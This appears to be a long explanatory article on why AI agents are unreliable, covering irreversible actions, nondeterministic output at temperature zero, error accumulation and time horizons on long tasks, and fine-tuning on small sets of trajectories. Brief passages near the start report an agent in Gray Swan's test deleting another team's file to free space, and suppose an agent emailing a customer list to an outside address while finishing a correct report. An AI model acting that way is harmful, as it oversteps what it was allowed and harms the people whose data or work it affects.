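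As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. People have to state precisely what they want, as they do when designing a reward, but unlike a flawed reward, a flawed theorem doesn't by itself train the model to do the wrong thing.

### Actions that can't be retried

Generate-and-check is safe only when a failed attempt does little harm. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails an average of 2.3 times before it succeeds. If it is writing a program, it can delete the failed versions, but if it is sending payments, it will have sent an average of 2.3 wrong ones, and the money may be hard to recover.

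Sklar's distinction between the result and the means has the same limit. It works when the means have no lasting effects, as when an agent tries several versions of a function. But if an agent emailed the customer list to an outside address while preparing an accurate sales report, the report would pass a check even though the means were harmful.

Retrying can also cause errors. If the connection drops just after an agent orders a payment, the agent may have no record of whether the payment went through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The payment software can prevent this by giving each order a reference number and refusing to process the same number again, but this works only if the agent reuses the number when it retries.

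For many actions, the system can check a draft before executing it. The agent could write ten versions of a payment order, and the software could execute only one that passes. Suppose 99% of drafts are right and the checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 payments, about 5 would then be wrong, compared with 100 if the system executed every first draft. But the checker can use only what is known before the payment. It can compare the amount with the order, but it may be unable to tell whether the parcel arrived broken.

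Developers can also make some actions reversible. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file did free up space, so it would have passed a check for that. If the delete command had moved the file to a holding folder for a week, the other team could have restored it. But the space would not have been freed until the week ended, so the agent would have had to wait to finish its task.

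## Does random sampling explain why agents behave inconsistently?

Random sampling does not fully explain why agents behave inconsistently. Agents still vary from run to run at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Some of this variation comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Engineers can now remove that part, but doing so slows the model down. Even an agent that always gives the same output for the same input can be wrong every time, and it can act differently when a user rewords a request.

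### Why output varies at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the answers also differed later in the text, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

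The differences start with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about this much precision, and their scores depend on very long sums.

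The order of addition changes because a server handles many users' requests in batches. It splits long sums into parts that the processor can add in parallel, and the fastest way to split them depends on batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would repeat its output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't control what other people send.

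Thinking Machines Lab found that inconsistent outputs don't come mainly from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. The operations a language model uses to generate text generally avoid this problem, and when the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical.

A small change in the scores affects the greedy choice only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by about 50% to 44% in one run, but "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in another run of the same prompt. Once two runs produce different tokens, their contexts differ, so the rest of the text can differ too.

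Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was under 2 points for the two models that don't write long reasoning. Long reasoning has more places where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and a single changed token can change the reasoning that follows.

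The text varied much more than the accuracy. On a larger set of 500 problems, over 90% of the same reasoning model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point. Many individual results could still have changed, because problems that went from right to wrong may have cancelled out others that went from wrong to right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted the changes directly in *Detent*. When they varied only the load on a server, the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

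Hosted models show similar effects. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports that the accuracy of five such models varied by up to 15% across ten runs, even with settings that should have made them deterministic.

### The cost of repeatable output

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the company improved one part of it.

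Higher precision also reduces divergence. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, only 2.2% of the answers to the 500 problems diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. They also tried storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and kept divergence below 3.4%.

Developers soon built the fixed order of addition into popular software for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for one such program, SGLang. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this mode slows SGLang by about 34%. A similar program, vLLM, has a setting for repeatable output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the setting as a beta feature and lists several dozen open models on which it has been tested.

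The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the load. Xin and colleagues tested two larger models on several processors at once, and the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They noticed that many fast routines give the same result for any batch, and that much of the variation arises when the server switches between routines, so Detent fixes the choice of routine in advance for each kind of workload.

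Some model developers now treat repeatability as a design goal. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built routines for training and running its models that give the same result for an input whatever else is in its batch, "with minimal performance overhead". Customers don't necessarily get a guarantee of repeatable output. Microsoft lets users of its Azure OpenAI service fix the seed, the starting value for the pseudo-random numbers, but its documentation warned in December 2025 that the output could still vary. A company that runs an open model on its own servers has more control over this variation.

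*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the fixed-order routines still depend on the type of processor, so a company that replaces its hardware may get different output. An agent's context also tends to contain something new on each run, such as the current time or an updated web page, so the model would repeat its output only if the developer also recorded and replayed everything the agent saw.

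### Repeating a random choice

Random sampling can be repeatable. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the temperature is 0.7 and the seed is fixed, so the software draws the same pseudo-random numbers in the same order and produces the same output every time.

The support agent issues an unwarranted refund when the software draws a number above 0.984. If a fixed seed produces 0.99 at that step, the agent will issue the refund every time someone replays the conversation, which lets a developer reproduce and study the mistake. But other conversations reach the same decision after a different number of draws, so about 1.6% of them would still end in an unwarranted refund.

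Repeatable output has a clearer benefit in reinforcement learning. The server that generates a model's attempts and the program that trains on them can round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In separate experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Xin and colleagues, training collapsed with this mismatch and stayed stable without it. Thinking Machines Lab also kept training stable by correcting for the mismatch statistically, so exact repeatability isn't the only remedy.

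### Agents at temperature zero

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton team tested complete agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each task five times. The tasks included 165 from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out another 24 τ-bench tasks that an earlier review had found to contain errors. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

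To measure whether an agent's results were the same from run to run, the team calculated its outcome consistency:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, at 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

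| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because the team wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest also scores 1, and a company can use it safely by giving it only the tasks it can do. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score 0.04 with unlimited runs. With five runs per task, it would average about 0.23, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

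Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to use the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. An overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well they predict their own failures. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy improved substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents got better at stating how confident they should be, but their consistency improved little.

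These results show that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make agents consistent, but not how much each cause contributes to the variation. Users couldn't change the temperature of the reasoning models, so the team ran them at their default settings, which may have included random sampling. The web pages that agents read for GAIA could also have changed between runs.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a small model a perfect consistency score on any task that is too hard for it, because it fails every time. A buyer who compared models by consistency alone could therefore choose a model that fails often.

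The team also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models did worse on the reworded tasks, though the latest ones generally showed modest improvements. Yet most models coped well when the team made their tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

Even if an agent always gives the same output for the same input, it may respond differently when a request is reworded. For example, it might cancel the subscription every time a customer writes "cancel my subscription" but never when a customer writes "end my plan." Customers rarely phrase a request in exactly the same words, so a company could remove every source of randomness and still treat two customers with the same problem differently.

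### Which differences go with failure

In Yagubyan's office tasks, differences in tool arguments were mostly harmless, but consistency in the sequence of tools predicted success. When a model's tool sequences for a task were at least 0.90 similar, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar.

A varying sequence of tools is a useful warning sign of failure, but the correlation with success was only 0.32. The variation may not cause the failures, because a difficult task could lead an agent both to try different tools and to fail.

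Vague requests made agents less consistent. For tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of the arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer tasks, and the similarity of the tool sequences was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that developers will gain more consistency by writing clearer tasks than by switching models. The experiment supports this better for arguments than for tools, because models didn't differ significantly in how consistently they chose arguments, but one open model, Llama 3.3, was clearly less consistent than the rest in choosing tools. The experiment also included only four vague tasks.

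Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run, because 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in those calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so most differences had to appear early. The check might miss far more differences on a task with hundreds of steps. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a lower temperature would have made the tool sequences more consistent or the agents more successful.

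### When an agent ought to vary

Some tasks require an agent to be unpredictable, such as the security patrol that Gu and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in about 70% of its calls and server D in about 0.1%, rather than choosing evenly. Greedy choice, which always takes the most probable option, would be even worse if its output were repeatable. The patrol would inspect the same server every time, and an attacker who chose any other server would always succeed.

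The random draw worked as designed in this test, but the probabilities it drew from were wrong. Gu and colleagues tried to correct similar biases by changing the temperature. When they asked models for random numbers, the results were more evenly spread at high temperatures but never matched the required distribution. At very high temperatures, the models also often gave the number in the wrong format.

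The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models tended to choose "left" and "right". Because the preference changed with the order of the list, it can't come only from how common each word was in the training data.

Later training seems to make the bias stronger, as it did with OLMo 3's random digits. The same happened with Qwen3-8B, another open model. Its pretrained version gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the version after further training gave one digit 66%. This is probably because later training usually rewards one best answer. Such training helps an agent that should always look up the order before issuing a refund, but makes it harder for an agent to spread its choices evenly when it should.

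The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1. The larger Qwen3 models used it to make an even choice, and a statistical test found no bias. Letting a model write and run its own code didn't always work. In one test, the code environment apparently started from the same seed on every call, so it kept returning the same value. The strongest model avoided this only after the prompt told it to set a new seed, for example from the clock. It is safer to have ordinary software draw the number and pass it to the agent.

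### Right once and right every time

If most of a model's mistakes came from unlucky draws, the model would usually get the same question right on another try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, using the default sampling settings, and estimated how often a model would be right under increasingly strict requirements.

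| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries across a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between tries. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so it repeated nearly all its remaining mistakes. With an independent 2.2% chance of a mistake on every try, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Removing the random draw would therefore barely improve this model's accuracy.

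Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite varied much more. It got many questions right on some tries but not others, so greedy choice might help on those where the right answer is its most probable one. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

Models from different companies made some of the same mistakes. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it were wrong. The other three variants together had 11 wrong answers. Independent random draws wouldn't produce this pattern. In about 8% of all wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed a detail that the researchers had changed.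 One would expect such mistakes if training data had made the familiar answer too probable.

More reasoning made models more consistent, even though generating longer text involves more random draws. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum, the model's score on the strictest measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. The extra reasoning probably led more runs to the same, correct answer. It helped much less with questions about images, which accounted for most of the mistakes.

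The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Human testers answered 90.8% correctly when given one question from each group. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the figures don't apply directly to agents.

Repeatable output isn't necessarily correct, so developers have to test for both repeatability and correctness. If a model's output is repeatable, one run shows how it will respond to that prompt, but developers can infer much less from it about how the model will respond to a similar one. In most of the groups where each of the top 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' test made any mistakes, the model made them on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on every try.

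## Do small errors build up over long tasks?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as LeCun's formula predicts, but their success rate on very long tasks falls more slowly than it would if every step carried the same risk. Accumulated errors explain only part of the decline, because longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways.

### A half-life for agents

Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software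 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success rate against task length.

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

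The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls with length:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord explains this by supposing that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that an agent that fails one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents are also poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

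Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents. It matched them about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord's curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

The rule fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a half-life of 1.5 hours they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. They actually completed more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, an arithmetical slip that doesn't affect his point.)

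In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

λ sets the overall level of risk, and κ describes how the risk changes during a task. If κ is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a κ of 0.37 for people. Newer models had a better λ, but their κ had hardly changed.

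This convinced Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, an agent completes more four-hour tasks than it would at a constant rate (20% instead of 6%), but fewer six-minute tasks (84% instead of 93%).

### Higher success rates

A company that wants an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 learns little from a 50% horizon, because the answer depends on which curve is right. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at success rate p on METR's curve is:

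horizon(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

β sets how steeply success falls with length. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies the three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Ord's half-life | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
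| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 31 seconds |

Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. But Ord points out that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in their set-up, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

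That paper found horizons four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. The gap has been wider for some later models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%, although it corrected an error in its curve fitting the following month.

Horizons seem to be much shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while his ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

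OpenAI's agents can often do much longer work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that the agents, without human help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were beyond an agent, however short the tasks were, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

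### Long tasks and hard tasks

Most of GPT-5's failures on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours came from tasks it couldn't do, rather than from bad luck on tasks it could. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so its chance of success at this length averaged roughly 50%. If every task had carried that same risk, six runs of a task would all have succeeded or all have failed only 3% of the time.

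Such differences between tasks can also make the risk appear to fall during a task when it doesn't, if the results are combined. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 56% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, doubling the length would square that rate, to 31%. But the agent completes 41% of four-hour tasks, as if the risk fell over time, because its successes at that length come almost entirely from the easy tasks.

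Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if an agent's results follow METR's curve and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the risk during a task could be falling, constant or rising. Hamilton's κ therefore doesn't establish that agents recover from their mistakes, or that people recover better. The human results also combine people of different ability, which would make their curve flatter in the same way.

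The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

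To isolate the effect of length, Zhao tested two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. The shorter and longer versions of the task began with the same steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on those first steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, where the models had to look things up.

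LeCun's error rate e can therefore rise with the length of the task. If e stays at 1%, an agent completes a 200-step task 13% of the time. If the longer task raises e to 1.5%, the completion rate falls to 5%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also raise its error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan for a long task and the knowledge it required, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models still failed as the task grew longer. They were also more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their mistakes from earlier turns, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

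Razied's chess example and the theory of imitation learning both give reason to expect this. Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but reasoning before answering reduced it. Reasoning lets a model work out the next step afresh instead of continuing the pattern in the context.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when the agent could otherwise have recovered from that mistake. Suppose an agent normally makes a mistake at 1% of its steps, but at 5% once its context contains one. If the first mistake comes at step 20 of 100, the agent will make about four more on average in the remaining 80 steps, compared with fewer than one at the normal rate.

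But an agent often needs to see its mistakes to fix them. One plausible compromise is to keep a failed attempt in the context until the agent has fixed the problem, then replace it with a short note about what worked. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback.

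Sinha and colleagues also conclude, more optimistically, that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete a 693-step task just as often.

### A million steps without an error

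The Claude model in Marcus's example almost never solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, which takes at least 255 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the puzzle with 20 discs. That takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and the models made all of them correctly.

The system split the puzzle into single moves and asked for each one separately, several times. It counted the answers as votes and made a move only when that move had enough votes. The system also solved the puzzle without errors using a simple rule in which the first move to receive three votes wins.

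Voting makes the system far more reliable if the errors are independent. Suppose each vote is wrong 0.1% of the time. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves is effectively zero. Under the three-vote rule, a wrong move is chosen only if at least three of five votes are wrong, which happens about once in 100 million moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 1%. But if each vote is wrong 1% of the time, the system will make about ten wrong moves on average, so the individual steps must already be very reliable for voting to work.

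Voting can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If a model prefers the wrong move 60% of the time at some step, the three-vote rule chooses it 68% of the time. A few steps in the experiment needed many more votes than the rest, which Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge could be a concern. In this case, the errors still varied enough for the right move to win every time.

The method suits the Tower of Hanoi because the procedure is known in advance. Each move depends only on the procedure and the current position of the discs, so the system can prompt the model for each move without including a long history that might contain mistakes. Each step also has only one right move, so votes are easy to compare.

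An agent looking for a bug in a large program can't divide its work like this, because what it should try next depends on what it finds. Two sensible next steps may also look different, which would split the vote. METR doesn't count easily divided work as a long task, for a similar reason. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. For tasks with fixed steps, such as checking every line of a ledger, splitting and voting could make length a minor problem, but a conventional program can often do such tasks without a language model.

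### Leaving the usual path

Most agents have to choose their steps as they go. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied how such agents go wrong, using published runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical work in applications such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion. Its tasks average about 20 rounds of tool calls. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each, for about 7,000 runs.

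Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65% always failed and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Lee concentrates on the mixed pairs, in which the model can evidently do the task, but 85% of the failed runs came from pairs that failed every time. However, three runs can't distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that rarely does, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each run fails all three about half the time.

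For each task, Lee listed the usual tools, those used in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. Lee then scored how closely each run's tools matched the list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. If the usual tools are search, read, edit and send, and a run uses search, read, edit and a web browser, its score is 3/5, or 0.6.

In the mixed pairs, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. That difference was associated with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. Unusual tool calls also tended to follow one another. The next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual after an unusual call than after a usual one, against a baseline of 18.1%.

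Lee concludes that random sampling pushes an agent off the usual path, that each departure makes the next more likely, and that this drift causes the failure. Lee argues that two runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance, so a difference in which tools they use can't come from the model's ability or the task's difficulty.

But chance affects everything an agent does, including things Lee's score leaves out. Suppose an agent enters the wrong date in an ordinary calendar search and finds nothing. It then tries the email archive and a web search, and gives up. The wrong date caused both the failure and the unusual tool choices, so steering the agent back to the calendar wouldn't help unless the agent also corrected the date. Lee concedes that the study can't rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

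The runs of unusual calls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were almost as pronounced in successful attempts (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7). An agent that reads five web pages in a row with an unusual tool produces such a run without making any mistake.

The timing of the gap in scores doesn't settle whether unusual tool choices cause failure. Successful and failed runs had nearly the same scores up to the halfway point. The gap was barely significant at 75% of the run and clear only at the end. Lee takes this as a sign of gradual drift, but we would also expect it if agents turned to unusual tools after something else had gone wrong. Some of the final gap may come from how the score is calculated. If a task ends with sending a report, an agent that gives up early never uses the sending tool, so failing lowers its score.

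The late gap can be consistent with Yagubyan's finding that runs usually diverge within their first two tool calls, because Yagubyan counted every difference between runs, while Lee measured only differences that go with failure. In Lee's mixed pairs, runs that began with a less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, so an unusual start did no measurable harm. Yagubyan's tasks were also much shorter. Lee's score ignores arguments and the order of calls, so a fatal early mistake, such as using the wrong date, would show up only later, through its effects.

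Lee proposes a monitor that checks each run at the 75% point and restarts the third of runs that match the usual tools least. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs in the mixed pairs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested the monitor, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the usual tools as closely as successful runs do. The average run in the mixed pairs succeeded 49% of the time, so an ordinary restart might achieve only about half of the estimated gain.

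A restart could still help if unusual tools are only a symptom of a hidden mistake, because it would discard that mistake too. But nearly 45% of the runs the monitor stopped would have succeeded if left alone, and restarting a run would resend any emails it had already sent.

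## How much do relevant and well-chosen examples improve an agent?

Relevant examples can greatly improve an agent, sometimes with fewer than a hundred trajectories, but mostly on tasks that resemble the examples. Researchers disagree about whether developers should look for better examples or collect more, largely because their experiments used models of very different ability and measured different things.

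### Seventy-eight examples

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on only 78 trajectories, one for each task. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 came from changes to popular software projects. Four doctoral students worked through each task with OpenAI's GPT-5 and kept trying until they succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens and include recoveries from failed attempts.

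On AgencyBench, a set of ten coding and research tasks, the model's score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A copy of GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 examples from another coding dataset reached only 47.8%. The last column of the table averages the paper's scores on seven other tests of coding and tool use.

| Training set for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
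| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |
| AFM web agent | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| AFM code agent | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |

The 78 examples added 28 points on AgencyBench but less than 4 on the other tests. When the models had no tools, the gain on those other tests was about one point. The 260 CC-Bench examples lowered the AgencyBench score by 16 points and slightly raised the average on the other tests.

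Much of the large gain probably came from how closely the training matched the test. Both cover software development and research, and the agent used the same command-line program in each. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their tasks with a request to build a web version of the board game Gomoku in five stages. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is also to build a web version of Gomoku, from a basic interface to an advanced computer opponent. If that request was among the 78 examples, the training included practice for one of the test's ten tasks.

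The experiment can't isolate the effect of quantity either, because the datasets also differ in their tasks and in who produced them. It shows that training on 78 relevant examples can work better than training on 10,000 less relevant ones. To find out whether 780 examples of the same kind would work even better, the researchers would have to train on larger samples from one source.

### Selecting the useful parts of a run

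Huawei's CodeArts team also argues for small datasets in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). Its selection method, STITCH, first uses a simple statistical model to discard unpromising runs, based on features such as how often the tools succeeded and how much code the agent changed. A language model then divides each remaining run into segments and scores them from 1 to 10. The team trains on the high-scoring segments, so it can still use the correct steps from a mediocre run.

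The team fine-tuned four models on 752 Python trajectories and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues. They compared STITCH with rejection sampling, an ordinary method that keeps successful runs.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
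| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The smallest model gained 16.8 points, partly because it learned to write commands that run. The two largest gained about 2 points, or ten issues out of 500, and rejection sampling made them slightly worse. The team suspects these models are close to the highest score they can reach on this benchmark.

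GLM-4.7 gained much more in ArkTS, Huawei's language for HarmonyOS apps. Few public examples of ArkTS exist, and it resembles the more common TypeScript. Before the extra training, the model often used TypeScript features that ArkTS forbids. This fault is consistent, so a lower temperature wouldn't correct it. After GLM-4.7 trained on 924 ArkTS trajectories, the share of 168 test apps that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. The share that also displayed what the developer had asked for, which another model judged from screenshots, rose from 31.5% to 44.1%.

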